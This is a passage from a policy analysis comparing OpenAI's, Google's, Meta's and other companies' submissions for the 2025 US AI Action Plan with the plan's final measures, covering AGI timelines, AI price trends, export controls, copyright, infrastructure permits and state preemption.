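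The evidence supports the tenfold rule better than the example. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in 2024 and 2025. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated a factor of 13 a year. The rate is about 75 a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7 a year two years later.

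Other measures show much slower falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of hundreds of models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in 2026. The data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task. The studies differ mainly in whose costs they track. A customer who keeps switching to the cheapest model that can pass an old test gets something like the thirteenfold saving, but one who always buys the best model does not, since Du found no steady fall in the prices of flagship models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that what firms actually paid per token fell 41% between March and September 2026.

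If efficiency alone made a fixed capability ten times cheaper each year, the same budget would buy ten times the effective resources. On the logarithm principle, AGI at 1,000 times current resources would then be three years away, even if spending never grew. This estimate assumes that prices fall only because of efficiency and that whatever makes old abilities cheaper also improves the best models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, AGI would be more than six years away. They also found that the cost of running benchmarks on new models had stayed flat or risen, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

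### How fast models beat benchmarks

The filing comes closest to implying a date for AGI in OpenAI's third principle, that improving a model takes less and less calendar time. As evidence, OpenAI said that computers once took 20 years to beat people at a newly introduced benchmark, then five, and now take one to two. It saw "no reason" for these advances to stop in the near future. OpenAI did not apply this pattern to AGI, but if AGI were a benchmark introduced in March 2025, the pattern would put its arrival in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI did not name any benchmarks or cite a source.

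Some tests fit the pattern. Researchers published GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, in November 2023, when experts in the relevant fields answered about 65% correctly. Roodman and Bye report that an OpenAI model released 14 months later, in January 2025, could score 75% on the Diamond subset.

A count made in March 2025 was bound to show that models beat recent benchmarks quickly, because a test introduced in early 2023 could be on a list of beaten benchmarks only if models had beaten it within about two years. This would be true even if benchmarks took anywhere from one to ten years to beat and the pace of AI progress never changed. The harder tests from 2023 would not have been beaten yet, so they would be left out of the average. OpenAI's pattern may well be real, but a fair estimate would have to count the unbeaten tests too.

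High scores can also overstate progress. Zhu examined nine benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found that six showed patterns consistent with test material having leaked into the newer models' training data. Excluding those six barely changed the models' ranking but substantially changed results that depend on the size of the gaps between models. AGI forecasts depend on those gaps as well as the ranking.

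### Which requests need AGI or China

None of OpenAI's five groups of requests depends mainly on AGI being near. The table shows which arguments for each group remain after setting aside that assumption, and then after setting aside competition from China. A later section covers which requests the government adopted.

| Heading | If AGI is decades away | If China is not a serious rival |
|---|---|---|
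| Partnership and preemption | Unchanged | The cost of complying with many state laws remains |
| Export policy | Less urgent | Only the argument about sales remains |
| Copyright | The race argument is weaker | The legal argument for fair use remains |
| Infrastructure | Mostly unchanged | The arguments about jobs and growth remain |
| Government adoption | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

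OpenAI complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and proposed a voluntary partnership, overseen by the Commerce Department and perhaps run by a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would share information about their models' capabilities and risks. In return, they would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state rules, or overriding them with federal law, would need an act of Congress.

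OpenAI argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That argument supports a single binding federal law as much as it supports a voluntary scheme. If anything, the approach of AGI weakens the case for a voluntary scheme, because officials have more reason to want binding rules if they expect much more powerful systems soon. Anthropic, which unlike OpenAI gave a date for such systems, was open to compulsory testing.

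On exports, OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule but move many more countries into the top one. A country would qualify by committing to "democratic AI principles" and posing a low risk of passing chips on to China, and would then face no cap on computing power. The middle tier would hold only countries with a history of letting controlled chips through, whereas Anthropic wanted tighter rules for that tier. China and its close partners would stay under strict controls, which OpenAI suggested extending to chips for running models on a large scale.

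Under OpenAI's test, a country's record counts against it only after chips have leaked. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Malaysia would presumably stay in the middle tier for that reason. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the proposal. It described the world outside China and its allies as a "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for everyone who might buy a product.

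OpenAI's most varied requests concerned AI infrastructure. It supported government investment funds, purchase guarantees and tax credits. It also proposed special economic zones with faster permits, a compact with allies on capital and supply chains, and training for electricians and other workers. It wanted the government to require AI companies to give computing power to public universities, one of the few obligations on developers in the filing. It argued mainly that investors' money would otherwise go to projects backed by the CCP.

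Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI set no gigawatt target or completion date. Its most ambitious proposal was a National Transmission Highway Act to expand power lines, fibre and gas pipelines. OpenAI said a transmission line can take ten years or more, so lines begun in 2025 would miss even the 2030 deadline unless permits became much faster. It also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise some orders. This could help sooner by getting turbines and transformers to data centres first. OpenAI wrote to the White House again in October 2025, but that letter belongs with the other US consultations.

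OpenAI also argued for faster government adoption of AI, a case that does not depend on AGI or on competition with China. It said federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. It asked for a faster route and for temporary waivers that would let agencies try AI tools about a year earlier. One proposed criterion was that a model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test such as MMLU. That would have been a poor filter, because MMLU leaves little room to tell good models apart. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023 and a far cheaper model scored 88% in 2025.

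Of OpenAI's adoption requests, those on national security depend most on rapid progress. The company wanted agencies to fund models trained on classified data, secure computing power for them immediately and speed up the security clearances that AI companies' facilities need. A year-long wait for clearance matters more if models improve greatly in that year, whether or not they are close to AGI.

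### Would losing fair use end the race?

The US doctrine of fair use permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission and favours uses that transform the original. OpenAI argued that training qualifies because its models learn patterns from works and are not meant to reproduce them. It contrasted this with the European Union, where developers may mine text and data unless rights holders opt out. OpenAI said this opt-out makes access to data unpredictable, especially for small companies. It made the same objection to the UK government's preferred reform, a similar exception that would let rights holders "reserve their rights".

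OpenAI then presented the legal question as one of national security. It argued that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever the law says, and that if American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". Its requests were milder. It wanted the US government to oppose foreign copyright rules that would bind American companies, assess how much data those companies can get, open up more government data and intervene in court cases where important principles were at risk.

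In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the journalist Casey Newton was open to the idea that some training is fair use, but called it "absurd" to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay for data. He pointed out that OpenAI was using DeepSeek to justify a policy it had sought before DeepSeek was widely known. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic and that he co-hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. In their own submission, more than 400 Hollywood figures asked AI companies to negotiate licences as other industries do.

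Newton objects to the weakest step in the argument. A company that loses fair use still has out-of-copyright works, government data and anything it licenses. OpenAI also claimed that rights holders would gain little from stricter rules because Chinese developers would ignore them. Rights holders would still receive whatever American companies paid.

OpenAI's own principle that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources also suggests a smaller loss. Under this principle, halving resources lowers intelligence by the same amount, however advanced the model is. A developer whose resources grow fourfold a year would make up that difference in six months. American companies also have far more computing power than Chinese ones, which would offset some of the disadvantage.

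The calculation depends on data and computing power being interchangeable, but they are only partly so. Copyright automatically covers nearly every recent book, article and web page, and no company could negotiate separately with millions of copyright owners. Without a collective licence or an opt-out system, a developer might lose most recent writing, rather than half of its data. A court could also award damages for models that already exist. In that case, American developers could fall well behind, and OpenAI would be exaggerating a real problem.

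Even then, Congress could change the law within a few years, and companies could buy licences in the meantime. As with export controls, a delay of a few years would leave the race "over" only if AGI were so near that the loser had no time to recover. OpenAI's strongest claim about copyright therefore depends on when AGI will arrive, and the filing gives no date for that.

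## Google, Microsoft, Meta and other developers on the 2025 US AI Action Plan

Google's submission (2025) is twelve pages long and dated 13 March, the same day as OpenAI's. Google mentioned AGI once, on page ten, writing that rapid advances in frontier AI, including "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", called for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security. It gave neither a date nor a definition. "Progress toward" implies even less about timing than OpenAI's "approaches", since a company can make progress toward something that is fifty years away.

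Google's web announcement, like OpenAI's, did not mention AGI. The head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said more about AGI in public, as a later section shows.

### The requests that follow the AGI sentence

Google wanted the administration to identify which capabilities of the most advanced models could threaten national security, and to work with industry on safeguards, standards and secure ways to share data. It also thought the government should be able to test models in areas where officials have unique expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It wanted NIST and the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for responsible scaling (strengthening safeguards as models become more dangerous), study ways to make models tamper-proof and help establish private evaluators.

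These requests are close to Anthropic's first group, except that Anthropic was open to compulsory testing. They also depend very little on AGI, because the sentence that mentions it also cites "rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities," which supports the requests equally well.

The passage comes under a heading about promoting American approaches abroad. It follows Google's argument that strong American standards would discourage foreign governments from demanding duplicate tests before a model goes on sale. Google then proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on narrow assessments of dangerous capabilities and other governments would accept the results. Google called this "test once, run everywhere".

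Google justified the norm by citing access to foreign markets. The norm could also improve safety, because few governments have the classified knowledge needed to test a model for weapons risks, and one good test is better than several poor ones. But other countries would then depend on the rigour of American tests, which Google wanted to keep voluntary.

### Requests based on competition and growth

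Google called a potential lack of new energy supply the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It cited a March 2024 projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic had set a target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 for the United States alone, but Google set no target. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines and public support for investment in new generation, which would help a growing industry whether or not AGI is near.

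Google also wrote that the computing power needed for training had historically doubled every six months, or quadrupled every year. OpenAI's scaling principle did not include such a growth rate, but Google did not say how much computing power AGI would need, so its figure does not imply a date for AGI either.

Google, itself a cloud provider, complained that the AI diffusion rule on exports imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to adjust the rule's tiers, but Google questioned the rule as a whole and promised a detailed analysis by 15 May. It agreed with Anthropic that the Bureau of Industry and Security needed adequate resources, and it suggested that the bureau use AI to catch smugglers. Google weighed export controls mainly against lost business. It did not discuss the value of delaying China's progress, the question for which an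 AGI forecast would matter most.

Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and it wanted a national approach to privacy. It argued that differing state rules slow development and make compliance uncertain. Fortune (2025) compared the filings and noted that Google did not oppose federal regulation, provided that it covered specific uses of AI and did not hold developers responsible for misuse.

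Google made a milder case than OpenAI for training on copyrighted work, and did not claim that losing copyright exceptions would end the race with China. It said fair use and similar exceptions let models learn without significantly affecting rights holders, and spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations.

Google mentioned China in its discussion of patents. It wanted to preserve inter partes review, a procedure for challenging patents that the patent office should not have granted. It cited a 2013 study that put the error rate for software-related patents at nearly 40%, and said that US patent grants to Chinese holders had grown by more than 30% in a year. It warned that foreign owners of bad patents could obstruct American developers.

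Google's request for investment in science and technology education from kindergarten onwards fits a long AGI timeline better than a short one, because a child who started kindergarten in 2025 would finish school in 2038. If Google expected AGI well before then, it presumably also expected human technical skills to remain valuable afterwards. The request is weak evidence of what the company believed, because support for schools is popular and easy to request.

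Google's request on liability is harder to defend if AGI is near. Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Casey Newton objected in Platformer that this would protect Google even if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and noted that developers often cannot see how customers use their models. This is reasonable when a bank uses a model to reject loans unfairly. But the developer has the most control over whether a model can help design a pathogen, so by Google's own principle it would bear some responsibility for that misuse. Such cases will become more common as models become more capable.

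### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

The evidence on these four companies is quotations and press summaries, not their full submissions. None of it gives a date for AGI, but the full submissions may. Fortune, Lima-Strong and two other outlets all left Google's sentence about AGI out of their summaries of its filing, and they could have missed a similar sentence in the other filings.

Meta, which makes the Llama models, argued mainly for open models, whose weights anyone can download. It gave its submission to Platformer, which quotes Meta as calling such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta argued that if the US government restricted their export, the world would build on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta also argued that open models lower prices and let developers who cannot afford to train large models work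 with AI. It wanted federal agencies to use open models, including for sensitive national security work.

Meta also asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use. Such an order would not bind the courts, which decide what counts as fair use.

Newton noted that Meta had not mentioned that researchers used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta could reply that China already has good open models and gains little from another. That argument holds only while American open models are no better than Chinese ones, and Meta presumably hoped they would be better. The arrival date of much more capable models also matters, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. An official who accepted Anthropic's forecast could support releasing the models of 2025 but want to restrict those of 2027.

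Microsoft had not published its full submission when Fortune made its comparison on 17 March. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* describes a summary in which Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electric grid, worker training and access to data. Microsoft also supported NIST and stronger protections against AI fraud. Carvão and colleagues quote Microsoft as urging defence and intelligence agencies to adopt American models and prepare for "emerging threats" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The closest these accounts come to a time horizon is Microsoft's statement that it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. Fortune also reported that Microsoft wanted more countries in the diffusion rule's top tier, but its source was a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

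PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* summarises the other two. Amazon wanted the government to speed up nuclear power projects and transmission upgrades, move its agencies from old data centres to the cloud, and promote international standards. It also wanted more investment in computing for classified work, where Amazon competes for business through its Top Secret Cloud.

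Mistral, a French developer with an office in California, joined Meta in defending open models. It also wanted antitrust enforcement against dominant companies, which could help it compete with larger rivals, including Meta. Mistral warned that too much regulation of chip exports could push innovation to other countries.

| Company | Wording on AGI | Date for AGI | Nearest time horizon | Main request |
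|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" | None | Growth in power demand, 2024 to 2026 | One national framework, with energy and data for developers |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | An undated race with China | No restrictions on open models |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Its investment in 2025 | Permits, electricity and data |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Electricity and government use of the cloud |
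| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Support for open models and antitrust enforcement |

It is unclear whether xAI, which makes the Grok models, or the chip designer Nvidia filed. Lima-Strong's round-up of 25 March lists neither, but it was incomplete. Carvão and colleagues include neither among their 16 large technology companies, although their definition of "Big Tech" covers Nvidia. The only company they name as not having filed is Tesla. They instructed their language model to label every technology company outside the 16 as "Small Tech", so a filing from either company could be among the 249 in that group. The list of respondents on NITRD's docket page would show whether either company filed.

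In July 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and others joined Nvidia in signing its open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open models strengthen competition and extend American leadership. The letter was not a reply to a consultation.

Organisations that do not compete to build the largest systems also supported open models. Hugging Face (2025), which runs a platform where developers share models, promotes open-source AI. IBM, which filed on 28 February, wanted export controls to cover hardware but not model weights. The Allen Institute for AI wrote that its recommendations would help America benefit from "powerful AI" (summarised in Ai2, 2025). That is Anthropic's term, but the institute appears to use it in the ordinary sense, for AI that is already useful, so a word search of the docket would not distinguish the two meanings.

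### What sorting the comments can reveal

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to give each comment two worldview labels from a list of six: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. They first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of organisation that wrote a comment and about 85% of the time on its worldview. They then used Gemini for the whole docket because it was much cheaper.

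Both models can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that the labels are accurate. Carvão and colleagues do not say whether the models had to match on one label or both. Two programs that each picked two of the six labels at random would share at least one label 60% of the time and both labels 7% of the time. The 85% rate is therefore impressive if it refers to both labels, but much less so if it refers to one. The researchers later added rules and counterexamples to the prompt but give no agreement rate for the revised version.

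Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 submissions and found two camps among the large technology companies. Traditional suppliers to businesses, such as IBM and Microsoft, tended to present themselves as responsible AI advocates. Frontier laboratories and internet platforms, including OpenAI and Meta, tended to be accelerationists. Safety advocacy was largely absent, with Anthropic the notable exception. The researchers also describe Intel as a safety advocate, but mostly because it wanted security features built into chips, which has little to do with the catastrophic risks in their definition of the label.

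Newton's word count in Platformer supports the general finding. The word "safety" appeared once each in the Google and OpenAI submissions and never in Meta's. Even Anthropic used it only in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and framed its concerns in terms of national security. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as both a national security hawk and a safety advocate.

None of this measures timelines, because the prompt covered each commenter's name, type and worldview, but not a date or a view on AGI. A company could want faster development to beat China, or more testing to avoid a disaster, whether it expected AGI in 2027 or 2045. The prompt also included an instruction to label any comment that emphasised American leadership in a global race as a national security hawk, so citing China's 2030 target would count towards that label.

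The study shows that Anthropic, the one large developer known to have submitted a short timeline, also stood apart in its concern for safety. A single case cannot show whether the short timeline led Anthropic to ask for testing or whether both came from the company's original purpose. To find out how common forecasts were, researchers would need to extract every timeline claim from the docket, with its exact wording, and have people check the results.

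The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to analyse the same docket in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 93% of the submissions came from individuals, and around 95% of those were about AI and copyright. These figures undermine Carvão and colleagues' description of the docket as a representative snapshot of American opinion. The institute extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. It found that frontier developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided topics such as civil rights and evidence of risks.

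A database of recommendations leaves out forecasts because a forecast is not a request for government action. Some of the 605 recommendations about evidence of risks called for the government to decide in advance how it would respond to different possible findings about AI's dangers. Officials could do this without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

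## Which company requests appeared in the final US AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, about four months after the companies filed. It has 30 headings grouped under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, it recommends more than 90 actions. Most are assigned to a specific agency, but the plan is only advisory. Alongside it, President Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies, covering political bias in the AI they buy, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

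The plan does not forecast when AGI will arrive or give a year by which AI will reach any level of capability. The terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. It also omits OpenAI's 2030 deadline for China. The phrase "most powerful AI systems" appears twice, but as an ordinary comparison, not as a use of Anthropic's term "powerful AI".

### The pace of AI in the plan

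The AI Action Plan's introduction promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but the plan does not say when they will happen. Its closest thing to a forecast is a warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been more specific when discussing these risks, expecting dramatic advances in such fields over "the next 2-4 years". The plan also says that the risks in American models probably indicate what foreign adversaries will soon have.

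Much of the rest of the plan is about AI as it existed in 2025. The White House wrote that the benefits of AI are limited by slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily by the supply of models. It also wrote that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. The plan does allow for some uncertainty, as it proposes a research hub in the Labor Department that would prepare scenarios for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

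None of this shows what the drafters privately expected. They may have disagreed about AGI, thought it too speculative for a government document, or not needed an AGI date to justify faster permits.

### The requests compared with the plan

The table grades 23 requests. "Same measure" means the plan contains substantially what the company asked for. "Same direction only" means the White House shared the aim but chose a weaker or different measure, and "contradicted" means the White House recommended the opposite. An asterisk marks a request that depends on a forecast of powerful AI or, for the 50-gigawatt request, of electricity demand.

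| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the government test models for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tests led by CAISI, with developers | Same measure |
| Require developers to test if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Make rivals' AI development an intelligence priority | Anthropic | Priority for intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Same measure |
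| Set security standards for AI computing clusters | Anthropic | Standards for military and intelligence data centres | Same direction only |
| Share threat intelligence with AI developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | A threat-sharing centre for critical infrastructure | Same direction only |
| Speed up security clearances | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nothing | Absent |
| Study the security of highly agentic models* | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
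| Fund chip export enforcement better | Anthropic, Google | More monitoring, but no budget | Same direction only |
| Restrict the H20 chip* | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Speed up permits for data centres and power | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others | Exemptions from environmental review, and federal land | Same measure |
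| Build 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027* | Anthropic | No target | Absent |
| Give federal employees AI tools | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access for all whose work could benefit | Same measure |
| Speed up security approval of cloud AI tools | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | Absent |
| Avoid special procurement rules for AI | Google | A political neutrality rule for language models | Contradicted |
| Add survey questions about AI at work | Anthropic | Analysis of existing data, and a research hub | Same direction only |
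| Study AI's effect on the tax base* | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Less federal money for some states | Same direction only |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Absent |
| Shield developers from liability for misuse | Google | A review of federal liability cases | Same direction only |
| Keep open models free of export limits | Meta | Support for open models, but no promise on exports | Same direction only |
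| Encourage developers to disclose testing and security practices | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Oppose broad disclosure mandates | Google | Opposition to burdensome rules abroad | Same direction only |

The plan contains the exact measure requested in four cases and matches only the general direction of the request in eight. It omits ten requests and contradicts one. These totals depend on what counts as a single request. Counting each kind of permit separately, for instance, would add several matches.

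Several of Anthropic's security requests appeared in the plan in a narrower form. The plan's security standards cover only data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, rather than all the clusters that train and run models. Anthropic also wanted AI laboratories and intelligence agencies to exchange warnings, following the model of the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that some industries use to pool reports of attacks. The White House recommended a new centre of this type, but for operators of critical infrastructure. It separately told agencies to help leading AI developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders.

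The White House also recommended safety measures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not requested. One is a research programme, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, on how models reach their outputs and how to control models and make them robust against attack. Another would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

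The plan's export measures mostly concern enforcement. The White House suggested using location features in advanced chips to check that the chips are not in forbidden countries, and OpenAI had proposed developing "hardware-enabled mechanisms" against smuggling. The White House also wanted new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The plan omits the AI diffusion rule's tiers, which OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to adjust, because the government had already announced the rule's repeal.

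In April 2025, a month after Anthropic filed, the government began to require a licence for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, much as Anthropic had wanted. In July, before the plan came out, it reversed course and said it would grant licences. The plan does not include Anthropic's request or mention the H20, but it describes denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". In its response to the plan, Anthropic quoted that line to criticise the July decision and argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can run a model. In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell its stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

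The plan has no export controls on model weights. The grade is "absent" rather than "contradicted" because controls on the weights of closed models would be compatible with the plan's support for open ones. The White House wrote that the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer", which suited Meta. Meta had also wanted federal agencies to use open models, and PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption* reports a September 2025 arrangement to make Llama more accessible to all federal agencies.

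The final plan adopts most of the companies' proposals for building power and data centre infrastructure faster. OpenAI had suggested exempting categories of AI infrastructure from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the plan includes new exemptions of this kind for data centres. It also includes Anthropic's suggestion to put power plants and data centres on federal property. It sets no target for generating capacity, whether 50 gigawatts or any other figure. It omits OpenAI's proposed transmission act and its idea of using emergency powers to give data centres priority for turbines.

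Agencies have since acted on the environmental measures. Insurance Journal's *EPA Aims to Speed Permitting for Energy, AI Infrastructure With Rule Change* (2026) reports that the EPA proposed revising a 2023 rule that gave states and tribes authority to protect waterways when reviewing federally permitted projects.

**Government purchasing.** The White House wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one, which is close to Anthropic's idea of an AI assistant for every government worker. It also wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". That conflicts with Google's request that agencies not create special requirements for a product just because it includes AI. The law firm Skadden's briefing *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) noted that it was not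 yet clear how the administration would decide whether a model qualified.

On labour data, Anthropic asked for new questions in government surveys. The White House told the statistical agencies to use "data they already collect" to study AI's effect on work. This is cheaper and faster, but existing surveys may not show which tasks people use AI for, which is what Anthropic most wanted to know. The research hub could fill this gap if it collects its own data.

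Congress dropped a moratorium on state AI laws from its budget bill weeks before the plan appeared, so the White House could use only the agencies' existing powers. The plan recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules obstruct the commission's work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as the moratorium idea taken as far as possible without legislation. These measures are still much weaker than preemption, because a state can keep its law by giving up the money.

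Although only Congress can enact preemption of state AI laws, the administration kept pushing for it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Rallies' *Trump Unveils National AI Framework for Data Center Power Permitting* describes a national framework intended to avoid fifty different state regimes.

The plan does not mention copyright, although Trump said in his speech announcing it that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. The White House also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that they did not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review helps developers, but it does not give Google the general protection from liability for misuse that it wanted.

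Anthropic asked the administration in its filing to encourage companies to share more about how they test and secure their models. It later wrote that it wished the plan had done more on this. Google had opposed broad disclosure mandates, and the plan included none, so the outcome suited Google better than Anthropic.

### Did requests tied to a date do worse?

Anthropic made all four requests that depend on a forecast, and none appears in the plan. Eight of Anthropic's 12 other requests in the table appear, at least in general direction. If forecasts made no difference and the eight missing requests were a random selection from Anthropic's 16, they would include all four forecast-dependent ones about 4% of the time (70 of 1,820 possible combinations of four).

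This is suggestive, but three of the four requests had other problems. Restricting the H20 would have reduced Nvidia's sales in China. A study of the tax base would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will not replace workers. A target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 would have let critics fault the administration if it fell short. The fourth request, the study of highly agentic models, is the most informative because it would have been inexpensive and had no obvious opponents. It may have failed because officials did not share Anthropic's sense of urgency, or because it was one line in a ten-page filing.

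Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by 2027 may also have helped in ways the table does not show, for instance by making officials take model testing more seriously. But an official could support the measures Anthropic got without believing the forecast. The OpenAI and Google submissions provide no further evidence on whether such forecasts help, since neither gave a date for AGI.

### The plan and the wider docket

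IAPP compared the plan with about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics, leaving out those from individuals. It then divided the plan's actions into those that matched significant trends in the comments and those that seemed to come from the administration's own priorities.

The requests that appeared in the plan were for training in AI skills, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. IAPP attributed the campaign against "woke AI" mainly to the administration, since only a few organisations had made it a priority. It also found that the plan went further than the comments did on chip manufacturing, export controls and the military's role in AI. The plan left out common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

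IAPP does not say how many comments made a trend "significant" and gives no counts, so another reader could sort the actions differently. Its categories are also so broad that "investment in energy" counts as a match whether a commenter wanted 50 gigawatts or one new power line. The result on copyright is harder to dispute. Nearly all the individual commenters raised it, yet the word does not appear in the plan, so officials did not choose topics by counting comments.

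The AI Action Plan did not include everything the large developers requested. It omitted protection for training on copyrighted work and the national approach to privacy that Google wanted. The absence of guardrails, however, suited most of these developers.

### Why a match does not prove influence

On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. The table supports this for testing and permits, but Anthropic's examples on procurement are weaker. It said the plan tasked the White House budget office with addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal AI adoption. That phrase comes from Anthropic's filing, not the plan, which gives the budget office the smaller job of bringing agencies together to pilot AI in public services. Anthropic also welcomed support for a national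 research computing programme that it had long backed but had not mentioned in its filing.

Other organisations also said the plan reflected their recommendations. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* includes Anthropic's statement alongside similar ones from the Business Software Alliance and an association of wholesalers, which found several of its recommendations in the plan. All of these claims can be true, because the plan can match a recommendation that had no effect on it. Just Security reviewed submissions from AI developers, think tanks, business groups and the media, and found that they converged on the same themes.

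Some of the matching measures were policy before the companies filed. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and created a council on energy production in February 2025. The plan credits no commenter, and all thirty footnotes cite laws, presidential orders or other government sources.

A match between a company's request and the plan is evidence of influence only to the extent that the measure was unlikely without the request. For illustration, suppose officials were certain to speed up permits if a company persuaded them, and 90% likely to do so anyway. Finding faster permits in the plan would then multiply the odds that the company persuaded them by only about 1.1. If officials had been only 5% likely to speed up permits without being persuaded, the odds would be multiplied by 20.

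*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, concludes that the similarities between the filings and the plan "should not be attributed to coincidence". It bases this on agencies' legal duty to consider comments, but that duty does not apply to a request for information. Dinesh also infers that Meta heavily influenced the passage on open models, on the grounds that no other top AI company discussed them. However, in the filing that Lehane signed, OpenAI argued that the country needs both open and closed models. Mistral and IBM also supported open models.

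Dinesh gives a much better example, from the Clean Water Act. Under section 404, a builder whose project affects a protected stream or wetland needs a federal permit, which can add a couple of years. For some common activities, the government issues a single nationwide permit instead. Meta asked for one that would cover data centres. The White House recommended exploring such a permit, and added that builders should not have to notify the government before construction. Officials would have been much less likely to think of this unprompted than of faster permits in general.

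There is good evidence that industry shaped the section 404 item, but not that Meta did so alone. In *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations*, Rogin and Corkery interviewed the WIRED reporter Molly Taft, who had found the same request in a filing from the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Meta, Amazon and Google. Taft added that the construction, oil and gas industries had complained about section 404 for years. The Army Corps of Engineers later announced a nationwide permit for data centres. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* criticised the permit for skipping an assessment of data centres' particular environmental effects.

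### How the government's testing body survived

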